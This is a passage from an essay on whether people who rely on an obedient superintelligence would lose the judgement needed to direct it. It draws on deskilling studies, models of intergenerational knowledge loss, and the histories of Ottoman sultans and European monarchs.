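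The ordinary chatbot raised pupils' scores on the practice problems by 48%, and the tutor raised them by 127%. But in the exam, pupils who had practised with the ordinary chatbot scored 17% lower than those who had never had AI. Many had just asked it for the answers. Pupils with the tutor did about as well as those without AI, so the tutor avoided the harm, but the gains in practice did not lead to any measurable gain in learning.

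The ordinary chatbot also got the problems wrong about half the time, and some of the harm may have come from its mistakes. A machine that was always right would remove that source of harm, but students would have even less reason to check its answers or try a problem themselves. The trial shows most clearly that good results with a machine are a poor sign of what a person has learned. A young commander whose first hundred orders all went well might have learned very little about the matters they concerned.

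Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found a similar effect in adults who already had related skills. Their *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), published by the AI company Anthropic, reports an experiment with 52 programmers, mostly early in their careers, who knew Python but not Trio, a Python library for writing programs that do several things at once. They had to complete two short tasks with Trio, and a random half could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI, on which the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. The AI group finished the tasks about two minutes sooner, but this difference was not statistically significant.

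The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding out why a program fails. Programmers who check an AI's work need that skill more than most other skills. The people without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them themselves, which Shen and Tamkin think is partly how they learned. Hegel's master would lack this experience because he never has to deal with the resistance of things.

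How people used the assistant seemed to matter as well. Those who handed the task over to it scored below 40% on average, while those who asked it to explain the concepts, or had it write code and then questioned it until they understood, scored 65% or more. This is weak evidence that asking questions protects learning, because each group had only a few members and people chose their own way of working. The more curious programmers might have done better with any method. The exercise took little more than an hour, so we can't tell whether the AI group would have caught up after a month with the library.

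### Failing to notice the loss

People who lose a skill, or never gain it, could make up for it by studying or taking more advice, but only if they know they lack it. In Bastani's trial, the pupils who used the ordinary chatbot did worse on the exam than the others but did not think they had learned less. The pupils who used the tutor wrongly thought they had done better than the rest. Tsim and colleagues cite two studies in which people who relied more on AI became worse at detecting its errors but no less confident.

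Some of this overconfidence arises without AI. Tsim and colleagues also describe a 2019 study of 157 first-year medical students, at least 95% of whom overestimated how well they had done when examining simulated patients. Beginners often lack the knowledge to see their own mistakes. AI can make this worse by producing competent work for them, which they may take as a sign of their own competence.

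An organisation can be just as unaware that it is losing a skill. In a 2023 case study, Tapani Rinta-Kahila and colleagues examined an accounting firm that had relied for years on software to manage records of fixed assets, such as buildings and machines. When the firm stopped using the software, its accountants found that they no longer knew how to do the work. The researchers concluded that reliance on the software had made staff and managers complacent. The staff no longer tracked what the software did, assessed its output or maintained their own competence. This is one firm, and the researchers reconstructed the decline afterwards. But the case is closer to a commander's situation than a cockpit is, because nobody was in danger, the work got done, and nobody noticed the loss until the firm removed the software, a step that nobody ever takes with the superintelligence in the scenario.

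A more direct study of whether people can verify AI answers is too weak to rely on. In *AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck*, Hümmer, Durner and colleagues (2026) surveyed students and staff at a German institute three times in about six months, with 21, 36 and 23 participants. They report that accuracy fell from 95.2% on the easiest of four maths problems to 47.8% on the hardest, and that many people who believed an AI answer were less sure they could prove it. But people would score lower on harder problems even without AI, and the study had no control group. The drop is also between problems, not over time, so it isn't evidence that anyone's ability declined.

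An obedient superintelligence would find unawareness the easiest of these mechanisms to correct. It could test a commander every year and tell him truthfully that he understood less about water than his predecessor had. But the commander would have to want the test and treat the result as a reason to act, which is difficult when everything seems to be going well.

### Calculators

When schools let pupils use calculators, the predicted harm to their mathematics mostly did not occur. Margondai and colleagues cite two reviews that combined the results of classroom studies. Ray Hembree and Donald Dessart reviewed 79 studies in 1986, and Aimee Ellington reviewed 54 in 2003. Both reviews found that pupils who used calculators generally did not become worse at mathematics, and often became better at calculating and solving problems.

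Ellington found clear improvements when pupils could use calculators in the test as well as in lessons. When they took the test without calculators, which is the only way to measure their own skill, the results were mixed, though calculators did no harm overall. Hembree and Dessart found generally good results with one exception. Sustained calculator use seemed to hold back the basic skills of average fourth-grade pupils, who are about nine. Children are still learning arithmetic at roughly that age, so the exception fits the idea that a machine does more damage before a skill has formed than after.

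The schools that introduced calculators also went on teaching arithmetic. A pupil with a calculator still had to read the problem, decide what to multiply by what, and notice if the answer was absurd. If commanders used a superintelligence in this way, specifying the problem and checking the result themselves, the calculator studies would be a good reason to expect them to keep their judgement, and perhaps to improve it, since they would have more time for the difficult part. The comparison depends on how much they leave to the machine's discretion. A commander who tells it to do whatever is best, instead of working out what he wants and asking for that, is more like a pupil who photographs the homework and has a machine solve it.

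Margondai and colleagues similarly suggest that generative AI might differ from older tools because it takes over the composition of thoughts as well as storage and calculation. They regard this as a hypothesis with limited support. They also cite a 2025 review of 57 studies covering more than 400,000 older adults, in which people who used more technology were less likely to suffer cognitive impairment. This counts against the idea that technology weakens minds in general, but some of the association probably arises because people whose minds are already failing tend to give up computers. The finding is also weak evidence about any particular skill, since a retired engineer can stay mentally sharp and still forget how to design a bridge.

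### From cockpits and classrooms to government

None of these studies tested anyone's ability to govern. Research on officials usually measures whether they defer to a machine's advice, not whether they lose skill by relying on it. Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc (2023), for example, ran experiments with Dutch participants, including more than a thousand civil servants, and found that they did not follow an algorithm's advice more readily than a human expert's. An experiment in which people make a single decision cannot show whether years of such advice would make them worse at the job. Computer scientists have paid little attention to the problem. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers at several leading AI conferences from 2022 to 2025 and found none on deskilling.

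The studies cover short periods compared with a commander's life. Shen and Tamkin measured learning on a single day, Bastani and colleagues over four lessons, and Budzyń and colleagues over three months. Short studies could overstate the harm, since people may learn to use a new tool better over time. They could also understate it, because they end before disuse has had much time to erode skill. Casner's pilots had used automation for most of their careers, but they had all learned to fly without it, and Casner and colleagues warn that their results might not hold for pilots whose early training put less emphasis on manual skills. Present-day ministers likewise learned to make decisions without a superintelligence, so we would learn little about a fifth-generation commander by studying them.

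Whether judgement fades faster than execution depends on what one counts as judgement. The studies bear unequally on the five abilities that go into competence:

| Ability | Most relevant evidence | Direction |
|---|---|---|
| Doing the work | pilots' handling of the controls; detection of adenomas | well kept by pilots; disputed for doctors |
| Specifying what one wants | calculators, indirectly | little sign of harm if people still set up the problem |
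| Foreseeing side effects | pilots working out what comes next | worse than handling |
| Checking the result | pilots' response to false instruments; programmers' debugging | worse than handling in pilots; less learned by programmers with AI |
| Weighing the ends | none | unknown |

Foreseeing and checking seem easier to lose than execution, at least in pilots. But the pilots' tasks mostly involved remembering a sequence of steps and keeping up with a moving aircraft, and few political decisions are like that. A commander deciding whether to dam a river can take a month and ask the servant to remind him of anything he has forgotten. Bainbridge herself noted that people without time pressure can be impressive problem solvers.

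Weighing the ends may be the most durable of the five, because ordinary life gives people practice in it. Someone who never designs a dam still has to choose between a demanding friend and a quiet evening, or decide how much risk to let a child take. Such choices teach people that choosing one good thing can mean giving up another, although they may not teach them to compare a flooded valley with two years of cheaper electricity for millions of strangers. If the superintelligence also met every private need, people would get less of this practice. Rousse's claim that caring requires practice would then become important, but nobody seems to have tested it on people who rely on machines.

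Commanders also differ from most of the people in these studies because they go on doing their own job. A pilot with a navigation computer stops navigating, but a commander with a servant still gives orders, perhaps more than any ruler before him. This practice might preserve his judgement, or even develop it if he had none to begin with. But in a 2009 paper, the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein argued that people acquire skilled intuition only if their environment is regular enough to learn from and gives them adequate feedback. Chess players and firefighters get this. Someone who decides on reservoirs and pension systems may wait thirty years to see what an order did, and by then many other orders will have affected the result. The servant could work out how much each order had contributed and report it honestly, which would be far better feedback than any politician gets today.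 To learn from the report, the commander would have to compare it with what he had expected.

Rulers may also have less skill to lose than this comparison with pilots suggests. In *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock reported on forecasts about politics and economics that 284 experts had made over almost two decades. Specialists did hardly any better in their own field than well-informed people from other fields. If most of a ruler's foresight comes from being generally well informed, commanders could give up all the specialised work and lose little foresight. But Berkeley undergraduates who had only short summaries of the facts did clearly worse than both kinds of expert. We should therefore worry about commanders who have never become well informed about anything and who first learn about each subject from the machine's summary.

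## How understanding is lost between generations

According to premise (4), the loss of understanding deepens as each generation of commanders hands over to the next. The second generation learns from people who remember a world without the superintelligence, but by the fifth, no such teachers are left. The experiments on pilots, doctors and pupils cannot test this because none lasted into a second generation. The available evidence consists of economic models, a disputed episode in prehistory and a few cases in which people had to relearn how to make something.

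### Why records are not enough

Written records can omit essential details because the experts themselves don't know that those details matter. When the United States refurbished its W76 nuclear warheads, it needed a material code-named Fogbank, which it had last made in the 1980s. The Government Accountability Office reported in 2009 that few records of the process survived and that almost everyone who understood it had retired or left. Engineers reconstructed the process, but the material came out wrong. According to an account published by Los Alamos National Laboratory, the original ingredients had contained an essential impurity that modern purification removed. The original workers had not known that the impurity mattered, so even a complete record of their knowledge would have left it out.

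The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi thought that an apprentice who watches a master picks up rules that even the master could not state. Ide (2026) quotes this view in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, and also cites the economic historian Joel Mokyr, who argues that no set of instructions is ever complete because writing a complete one would cost too much. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser, and found none that had succeeded using published papers alone.

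Commanders never have to make things like Fogbank or the laser, but some judgement is tacit too. In Ide's example from investment banking, filling in a financial model is routine, but choosing the right model and noticing an odd figure that the standard checks missed take experience. A commander reading the servant's forecast for a dam makes a similar judgement when deciding which of the dam's consequences to ask about.

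Heirs may also not realise what they lack. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described a "shifting baseline" among fisheries scientists. Each generation took the fish stocks at the start of their careers as normal, so each accepted smaller stocks than the last. Commanders might similarly judge their own competence against the predecessors they had met. An honest superintelligence could correct this by showing them recordings of the first commanders questioning a plan. The heirs would see that the first commanders asked different questions, but they might not see why those questions were better, just as a weak chess player can watch a grandmaster's move without understanding it.

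### An illustrative model

A simple model shows what it would take for the loss to deepen. Its numbers are invented. Let the first commanders have a competence of 1, and let

competence in the next generation = 0.8 × competence now + gain from practice.

The table follows four cases over five generations. In the last two cases, a shock has already reduced competence to 0.35. The shock could be an epidemic that kills the best teachers, or one generation that neglects its children's education.

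| Case | Start | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No practice | 1 | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.51 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0 |
| Gain of 0.1 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.66 | 0.5 |
| Gain of 0.1, after a shock | 0.35 | 0.38 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.5 |
| The same, but practice stops below 0.4 | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.14 | 0.11 | 0 |

The figure of 0.8 is the share of competence that passes to the next generation without any practice, and it determines how fast competence declines. After five generations without practice, competence would be 0.77 if the share were 0.95, and 0.03 if it were 0.5. Nobody has measured this share for anything like government.

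Each generation inherits only four-fifths of the previous one's competence, so the amount lost shrinks as competence falls, until it equals the constant gain from practice and the decline stops. In this version, premise (4) is true at first but later becomes false. It then matters a lot whether a commander with a competence of 0.5 can still judge an order.

The threshold of 0.4 makes a temporary setback permanent. One reason to expect such a threshold is that practice needs somebody who can set a useful exercise and recognise a good answer. The threshold also means that a slightly smaller gain can lead to the loss of competence without any shock. With a gain of 0.07, competence would level off at 0.35 if there were no threshold. With the threshold, practice stops when competence falls below 0.4 in the twelfth generation, and the remaining competence is then lost.

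Two papers from 2026 develop these ideas further. Meng (2026), in *Cognitive Debt*, applies almost the same equation to one person over time. In each period, the person loses some ability and gains some through unaided work and deliberate practice. In Meng's model, people who rely on AI also build up a "debt" of work they could not have done or checked themselves. This debt does no damage until the AI fails or meets a task beyond its abilities. An obedient superintelligence would never fail, so its commanders would not face the crises Meng predicts.

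*Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity* (Battu, 2026) derives the threshold instead of imposing one. Battu assumes that people rebuild a skill through exploratory work, such as diagnosing problems and testing alternatives, and that an hour of this work rebuilds more when more skill is left. In Battu's numerical example, if people do 60% of the maximum exploratory work, skill that starts above 0.21 settles at 0.79, while skill that starts below 0.21 fades to nothing. If they do less than 50%, skill fades to nothing from any starting point. A group that has fallen below the threshold does not recover just because it gives up AI. These results depend on the assumption that rebuilding is hardest when little skill is left. If it were easiest then, as it often is for a beginner learning a language, skill would recover smoothly.

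### Learning from the best

Ide models how skill spreads through a whole economy. People live for two periods, first as novices and then as experts. Experts hire novices for the routine tasks that machines can't do. A novice who works for an expert becomes as skilled as that expert in the next period. In Ide's numerical example, each working expert needs 1.7 novices. Since there are as many novices as experts, only the best 59% of experts get novices, and the skills of the rest are lost when they die. The best experts' skills therefore spread, and output grows by about 30% per generation.

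If machines take over more of the routine work, each expert might need only 1.2 novices. Everyone still has a job, but the best 83% of experts now train somebody, so some novices learn from experts who would not have had apprentices before. With Ide's example numbers, output rises by 68% at once, but growth falls to about 10% per generation. By the third generation after the change, output is slightly lower than it would have been without the new machines.

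Novices would pay to learn from the best experts, but they have no savings, and lenders will not accept knowledge as security because they cannot verify or repossess it. Novices can offer only their labour, which the machines have made less useful. Experts therefore give up apprentices too readily, ignoring what those apprentices could later have taught others.

Ide shows that other effects can reverse this result. Machines might save experts enough time to take on more projects and more novices in total, and automating chores that teach novices nothing does no harm. Ide thinks the early evidence on generative AI fits the pessimistic case better, and cites a study by Hosseini and Lichtinger in which firms that adopted generative AI cut junior employment by 9% relative to other firms, with no effect on senior employment. Nobody has yet tracked whom the displaced juniors learned from afterward.

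In Ide's main case, skill keeps growing, only more slowly, so the model does not by itself support a decline. Growth stops if each expert needs only one novice, and if experts need fewer than that, some novices learn from nobody. Under an obedient superintelligence, experts would need no novices. The model then implies that expertise disappears with the last experts, within a single generation, but this is too pessimistic because people in the main model can learn only by working for an expert. A commander could teach a successor without needing her labour, as many monarchs have tried to do with their heirs.

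### Tasmania

Novices in Ide's main model copy their experts perfectly. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich modeled imperfect copying in a 2004 paper, *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, and used the result to explain why Aboriginal Tasmanians had an unusually simple set of tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from mainland Australia more than ten thousand years ago. When Europeans arrived, the few thousand people living there had about two dozen kinds of tool and no boomerangs, spear-throwers or fishing nets. Archaeologists have found that earlier Tasmanians made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but had stopped doing both by roughly 3,500 years ago.

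In Henrich's model, everybody in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person. Most do worse than their model, but by luck or insight a few do better, and the next generation copies the best of those. If *N* people are learning, average skill changes in each generation by

−*α* + *β*(0.577 + ln *N*),

where *α* measures how much skill a typical copy loses and *β* how much copies vary. With more learners, somebody is more likely to surpass the old master. When *α* is five times *β*, as it might be for a simple skill, about 83 learners are enough to maintain it. When *α* is eight times *β*, it takes nearly 1,700. A population that shrinks or becomes isolated can therefore keep its simple skills and lose its difficult ones, even though everyone is trying to learn from the best.

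Another anthropologist, Dwight Read, disputed this in 2006, arguing that the complexity of hunter-gatherers' tools depends mainly on their environment and the risk of going hungry, and that the Tasmanians' tools were adequate for the life they led. Other scholars suggested that the Tasmanians gave up fish because seals and other animals offered more fat for the effort. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) did find that larger island populations in Oceania had more kinds of tools, but their study compared only ten societies. In a 2016 review, Krist Vaesen and colleagues concluded that the evidence does not support population size as an explanation in general.

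It is hard to tell whether the Tasmanians forgot how to fish or decided not to. James Cook recorded in 1777 that they refused the fish his crew offered, which could mean that nobody remembered fish as food, but they also refused bread. Tasmania is therefore weak evidence that a society can lose valuable skills without noticing. It is even weaker evidence about judgement, since the islanders did all their own work and may have judged their circumstances very well. The mathematics is more useful for commanders, because it implies that a ruling council of a hundred people who learned only from one another could maintain a simple skill but not a difficult one.

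### When good advice stops people learning

Henrich's learners always try their best, but people with an excellent adviser may not. The working paper *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models what happens if they don't. In the model, a good decision requires both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. A doctor, for example, has to understand diseases in general and know about her patient, and knowing about the patient is worthless without the general understanding. When she studies a case, she learns about her patient and also adds a little to what all doctors know. She does it for the patient's sake, so she ignores the value of that contribution to everyone else.

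Shared knowledge also goes out of date, because the world changes. If *X* is the precision of shared knowledge now, *L* is what the present generation adds and *D* is how much the world changes, then the precision *X*′ that the next generation inherits is given by

1/*X*′ = 1/(*X* + *L*) + *D*.

In the model, AI gives advice about particular cases. This advice improves today's decision but reduces the reward for studying the case oneself. People therefore study less, and the next generation inherits less general knowledge. That makes studying less rewarding for them too, since knowledge of a case is useful only to someone with the general understanding to apply it.

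Whether this ends in collapse depends on the elasticity of effort, which measures how sharply people cut their effort when the reward falls. At an elasticity of 1, a 10% cut in the reward reduces effort by 10%, and at an elasticity of 4 it reduces effort by about 34%. The critical value in the model is 4. When shared knowledge is already scarce, halving it reduces the learning needed to maintain it to a quarter, but at an elasticity of 6 people's effort falls to an eighth, so knowledge shrinks towards zero. Above the critical value, a society that starts with enough knowledge can still keep it unless the AI's accuracy passes a second threshold, beyond which knowledge collapses from any starting point.

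Below an elasticity of 4, shared knowledge always recovers from a setback, but the level it recovers to falls toward zero as the AI's accuracy increases without limit. An obedient superintelligence would give about the most accurate advice possible, so in this model its commanders would end up with little or no shared knowledge whether the elasticity was above or below 4.

Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, object that nobody has measured the elasticity the result depends on. They expect it to vary a great deal, because doctors and engineers have licences and reputations to protect and face legal liability, so they don't abandon their training just because a machine answers well. The best real-world evidence they discuss for the mechanism is a fall of about a quarter in questions on Stack Overflow, a public forum for programmers, in the six months after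 ChatGPT appeared. But programmers may have kept reasoning just as much in private. Commanders might well be more elastic than doctors, since nobody licenses them or can sue them for malpractice, though some would presumably still study out of pride or a sense of duty.

Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that each generation in the model lives for only one period. Real generations overlap, and many older experts teach what they know for reasons that have little to do with the reward for solving today's case. Robbins compares them to grandmothers, whose help to their families is, according to one theory, why humans live so long after they stop having children. Even a small, steady contribution from older experts keeps shared knowledge from settling at zero.

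Robbins is right about the mathematics, but under an obedient superintelligence the supply of such experts would run out, because the first grandmothers learned by doing the work and their granddaughters would not. If living experts in the illustrative model provide a gain of 0.1 for three generations and nothing after that, competence falls to 0.31 after seven generations. Without them, it falls to 0.33 after five, so the experts delay the loss by about two generations.

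### A machine that needs no human knowledge

In the basic version of their model, Acemoglu and colleagues assume that only people produce general knowledge. In an extension, AI also adds to the shared stock by generating "synthetic data", such as computer-checked proofs. This adds a constant to *L* in the equation, so knowledge never falls to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces knowledge. Kallel and El Louadi argue that if AI adds enough general knowledge, as AlphaFold did by predicting the structures of proteins, the collapse may not happen.

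An obedient superintelligence would do all the science, so its contribution would be very large. The equation then gives a precision close to 1/*D*, the highest possible in a changing world, even if no human ever studied anything. The collapse of shared knowledge, the paper's main result, would not occur.

This doesn't settle the matter for commanders, because in the model everybody can use the shared stock of knowledge without effort. A superintelligence could fill a library with everything worth knowing about rivers, but a commander would still have to read and understand some of it. Commanders' ability to judge orders depends on what they themselves understand, and a fuller library does not prevent that understanding from collapsing.

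The superintelligence would also change Henrich's result. Copying errors accumulate because each generation copies the last, but a superintelligence that never dies would let every generation copy the same expert, so a fifth-generation apprentice could end up as good as a first-generation one. The engineers who needed Fogbank had nobody left to learn from, whereas commanders would always have a teacher that could demonstrate the work and correct their attempts for as long as they liked. It could also set and mark exercises for the least competent of them, which removes the best reason for a threshold like 0.4. Premise (4) therefore looks false if it means the knowledge becomes impossible to recover.

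But people still have to want the lessons. Only one part of Acemoglu and colleagues' argument still applies, the feedback between understanding and effort. If a commander who understands little gets little out of studying, and her children see no reason to study at all, each generation could be less interested in the subject than the one before, even with a perfect teacher always available. Like Russell's conjecture that people learn mainly because they have to, this is a claim about motivation, and there is no good evidence on how quickly such motivation fades or whether it settles at some modest level.

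People practise weighing goals in ordinary life. This ability might also pass down more reliably than technical understanding, because children learn much of it at home.

### Commanders who live for centuries

A superintelligence that did all the science might well find a way to stop ageing. If the first commanders never died of old age, they would not need heirs, and premise (4) would hardly apply. They would remember the world before the superintelligence, and could compare each new order with that world as well as with their previous order.

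Each of them could still lose understanding through disuse, as pilots and accountants can, and over a much longer period than any study has covered. Even a commander who forgot nothing would fall behind as the world changed. In Acemoglu and colleagues' equation, uncertainty, 1/*X*, grows by *D* in every period in which nobody learns anything. If a commander's uncertainty starts out equal to *D*, after nine such periods it will be ten times as large and her typical error about three times as large. She might have known a great deal about hospitals in her youth, but three hundred years later that knowledge could be out of date because those hospitals no longer existed.

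Her successors might also have corrected some of her mistakes. Pierre Azoulay and colleagues (2019) found that after 452 eminent scientists in biology and medicine died early, outsiders published more in their fields, often drawing on different ideas. This suggests that the presence of a dominant figure had kept them away. A commander who lived for a thousand years could keep newcomers away for much longer than any professor, so long lives preserve the first commanders' mistakes as well as their understanding.

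Commanders who did not age could still die in accidents. If each had a 1 in 2,000 chance of dying in any year, a council of a hundred would have a vacancy about every twenty years, and about 61 of the original members would still be alive after a thousand years. A new member could work beside them for centuries, a far longer apprenticeship than any heir has had. She could learn a great deal from them about giving orders, but it would have been a very long time since any of them had run a hospital or built a dam.

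## Hereditary rulers and heirs as a test

Commanders who do grow old will need heirs, and many people in history have inherited command. Kings and sultans gave orders about taxes, canals and wars that other people carried out, so their families come closer than most to a line of commanders who did none of the work. If premise (3) is true, the heirs who grew up furthest from that work should have given the worst orders. If premise (4) is also true, ruling families' orders should have got worse with each generation.

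### Ibn Khaldun's four generations

The North African historian Ibn Khaldun argued in *The Four Generation Rule*, a passage of his *Muqaddimah* (1377), that prestige lasts at most four generations in one family. The man who builds the family's position knows how much work it took and keeps the qualities that made it possible. His son learns from him in person but is inferior to him, as someone who has studied a thing is inferior to someone who has done it. The grandson can only imitate, and relies on tradition instead of judging for himself. The great-grandson thinks the family's position never took any effort and that people respect him for his birth. He despises the qualities that made his family great, and the family loses its position.

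The first three steps are very close to premise (4). The first commander would know how a hospital works. Her son would have heard her explain why she turned down a plan to close the small hospitals, and her grandson would know only that the family keeps them open. The fourth step fits less well, because a commander who believed that an obedient superintelligence's obedience came with his birth would be right. Ibn Khaldun's last heir wrongly believes this about his people, and he finds out when they transfer their loyalty to another branch of the tribe.

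Ibn Khaldun has little evidence for the figure of four generations. He cites the Torah's warning about the third and fourth generations, and Joseph's place as the fourth in a line of noble men. He also allows that some houses fall sooner and others last into a fifth or sixth generation. Every king of France until the Revolution descended from Hugh Capet, who took the throne in 987, so a family can keep its position for far longer than six generations, regardless of how much its kings understand.

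A family could also decline in this way even if every heir had as much practice as the founder. In lecture slides on family firms, the economist Randall Morck (2025) gives this rule for how children's intelligence relates to their parents':

child's IQ = 40 + 0.6 × parents' average IQ + chance,

where chance accounts for 75% of the variation. Suppose a founder and his wife both have an IQ of 130, and each heir marries somebody as intelligent as himself. The expected IQ is then 118 in the second generation, 111 in the third and 106 in the fourth. This looks like Ibn Khaldun's sequence, but nobody has forgotten anything. Founders are exceptional people, and their descendants are on average more ordinary. The decline also levels off at 100, as competence did in the earlier model of transmission when practice continued. IQ is not the same thing as judgement, but any partly inherited talent would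 behave similarly, so comparing heirs with founders exaggerates the harm done by an easy upbringing.

### The Ottoman princes

A better comparison would take one family and change how it brought up its heirs. The Ottoman dynasty did something like this around 1600.

In the fifteenth and sixteenth centuries, Ottoman sultans sent their teenage sons to govern provinces. Each prince had a tutor and a small court, and learned to raise taxes, settle disputes and command troops. When the sultan died, the sons often fought for the throne, and the winner usually had his brothers killed. Selim I governed Trabzon, on the Black Sea, for more than twenty years before he forced out his father in 1512 and defeated his brothers. Within five years he had conquered Syria and Egypt. His son Suleiman the Magnificent governed Caffa in Crimea and then Manisa in western Anatolia before reigning for 46 years.

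By the late sixteenth century only the sultan's eldest son went out to govern a province. Mehmed III was the last sultan to have done so as a prince. He came to the throne in 1595 and had nineteen brothers killed. His son Ahmed I succeeded him in 1603, aged thirteen, and let his brother Mustafa live. From then on princes stayed in the palace, eventually in guarded apartments known as the *kafes*, or cage. They had servants and some teaching but no work, and they could not have children. After 1617 the throne increasingly went to the oldest male in the dynasty, so a prince might spend decades waiting for his brothers and uncles to die.

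The first confined heirs to take the throne were terrible rulers. Mustafa I had been confined for about fourteen years when he became sultan in 1617. Palace officials removed him after three months because they thought him mentally unfit. Rebels restored him in 1622, but he lasted little more than a year. Ibrahim, who became sultan in 1640, had spent his youth in the palace while his brother Murad IV had other brothers executed. Chroniclers report that he would not believe he was sultan until he had seen Murad's corpse. His reign was erratic and ruinously expensive, and in 1648 officials and soldiers deposed and strangled him. Osman III became sultan in 1754 after half a century of confinement and replaced his grand vizier, or chief minister, several times in less than three years.

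Other sultans do not fit the pattern. Selim II had governed provinces for more than twenty years, but as sultan he left most business to his grand vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha. Murad IV grew up in the palace and became sultan at eleven. His mother and a series of ministers ruled for him for nine years, and he may have learned by watching them. He then took control, ruled brutally but effectively, and recaptured Baghdad from Persia in 1638. Suleiman II had spent nearly forty years in confinement before he became sultan in 1687. Two years later he appointed a new grand vizier, Fazıl Mustafa Köprülü, who restored order to the finances and retook Belgrade. If the choice was really Suleiman's, it suggests that a man with almost no experience can still recognise a good adviser, and a commander with an obedient superintelligence would have a better adviser from the start.

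Historians also dispute whether the sultans' upbringing did much harm to the empire. Koçi Bey, who wrote a treatise of advice for Murad IV around 1630, blamed the empire's troubles partly on sultans who had withdrawn from daily government. Many twentieth-century historians also described a long decline under feeble rulers, but more recent scholars have largely abandoned that account. In *The Imperial Harem* (1993), Leslie Peirce argued that the sultans' mothers, who often governed for them, helped keep the dynasty going. Baki Tezcan, in *The Second Ottoman Empire* (2010), described a wider political class of judges, soldiers and officials who had gained the power to limit the sultan. Members of this class deposed five of the nine sultans who came to the throne in the seventeenth century. The empire was at its largest in Europe in the 1670s, two generations after princes had stopped governing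 provinces.

If Peirce and Tezcan are right, the confined sultans may well have been poor judges of orders, as premise (3) predicts, but other people increasingly made the decisions. An obedient superintelligence would make decisions in its commander's place only if the commander let it.

### Capable and incapable monarchs

Ottinger and Voigtländer (2025), in *History's Masters*, tried to measure how much a monarch's ability usually mattered, which stories about individual sultans can't show. They studied thirteen European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries, starting from the ratings of Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist. In 1913 Woods rated rulers as capable, incapable or neither, and separately rated how well their states did. In the 339 reigns with both ratings, he classed 123 rulers as capable and 128 as incapable. The two ratings had a correlation of about 0.6.

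Woods made both ratings himself, however, and may have thought a king clever because his country prospered. To address this, Ottinger and Voigtländer used inbreeding in royal families. Inbreeding tends to reduce a child's cognitive ability, and under hereditary succession the child inherited the throne anyway. The coefficient of inbreeding, which is the chance that a person's two copies of a gene come from the same ancestor, is 6.25% for the child of first cousins and 25% for the child of a brother and sister. Carlos II of Spain, whose parents were uncle and niece, had a coefficient of 25.36% because his ancestors had been marrying each other for generations. He did not speak until he was four, and one historian judged him incapable even of choosing his own ministers.

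The calculation has two steps. Rulers whose inbreeding was one standard deviation (a common measure of spread) above average scored 0.314 standard deviations lower on ability, and their states scored 0.253 lower on performance. If inbreeding harmed states only through the ruler's ability, the effect of ability on performance is

0.253 / 0.314 ≈ 0.81.

A ruler one standard deviation more capable raised the state's performance by about 0.8 standard deviations. Woods's opinions could also have affected his rating of the state, but the same method shows a gain of about 16% in territory over a reign, which anyone can check on a map. Royals might have married cousins because their state was already in trouble, so Ottinger and Voigtländer repeated the test using only the inbreeding that came from marriages before the parents' generation. They got similar results.

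The ratings of ability are rough. Ottinger and Voigtländer had a research assistant re-rate 171 of the rulers from encyclopedias for their *Supplement to History's Masters*. The assistant agreed with Woods on 98 of them and gave 20 the opposite rating.

Capable monarchs also got into fewer foreign wars and won a larger share of the battles they fought. This is especially relevant to commanders because the king decides whether to start a war, even if his generals do everything else. It is fairly good evidence that a ruler's judgement affects the quality of his orders, which supports premise (1). But the study provides almost no evidence about premise (3), because inbreeding harms a prince's abilities whether or not he practises governing as he grows up.

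The monarchs also do not show the steady loss that premise (4) predicts. Their average ability fell slightly over the centuries, but inbreeding increased over the same period and could explain the decline. Dynasties could recover, too. When Frederick the Great became king of Prussia in 1740, his family had ruled Brandenburg for more than three hundred years, and historians usually count him among its ablest members. Carlos III, who inherited the Spanish throne in 1759, chose good ministers and governed well. But both kings grew up among people who understood armies and treasuries, so an heir could learn from them even if his father had learned nothing.

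Parliaments seem to have protected countries from bad kings. Ottinger and Voigtländer classed a ruler as constrained if there were substantial limits on royal power shortly before the reign began. Among unconstrained rulers, one standard deviation more ability increased territory by about 14%. Among constrained rulers, they could not distinguish the effect from zero. Only some 16 of the 332 reigns (about 5%) met their definition, so this estimate depends on very few rulers. But they found the same pattern when they measured constraint by how often parliaments met. Where parliament sat in about half of all years, the king's ability made no difference.

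Parliaments may have blocked bad orders or taken the decisions away from the king. In either case, the country relied on other people who had some understanding of its affairs and the power to refuse. A council of commanders could give its members the same power, but members who had all grown up under the same superintelligence might miss the same mistakes.

### When hereditary rule went with higher growth

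Some evidence favors heirs. In *The Logic of Hereditary Rule*, Besley and Reynal-Querol (2017) studied 2,097 national leaders between 1874 and 2004. They counted a leader as hereditary if a parent or grandparent had also led the country. In countries with weak limits on the leader's power, income per person grew about 1.03 percentage points a year faster under hereditary leaders than under others. Heirs made no difference to economic growth where strong institutions limited the leader's power. This does not contradict the results for monarchs, because Ottinger and Voigtländer compared heirs with other heirs, while Besley and Reynal-Querol compared them with leaders who had come to power in other ways, including coups.

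The hereditary leaders were not better prepared. They were less likely to have a university degree, and they took office at 42 on average, compared with 53 for other leaders. Besley and Reynal-Querol suggest that they had a better motive. In their model, a leader wants a child to succeed, and the people who choose the next leader make this depend on good government. Good government costs the leader *c* in effort, and passing on power is worth *B*. A popular child would succeed anyway, which happens with probability *q*. Governing well is therefore worthwhile for the leader only if

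(1 − *q*)*B* > *c*.

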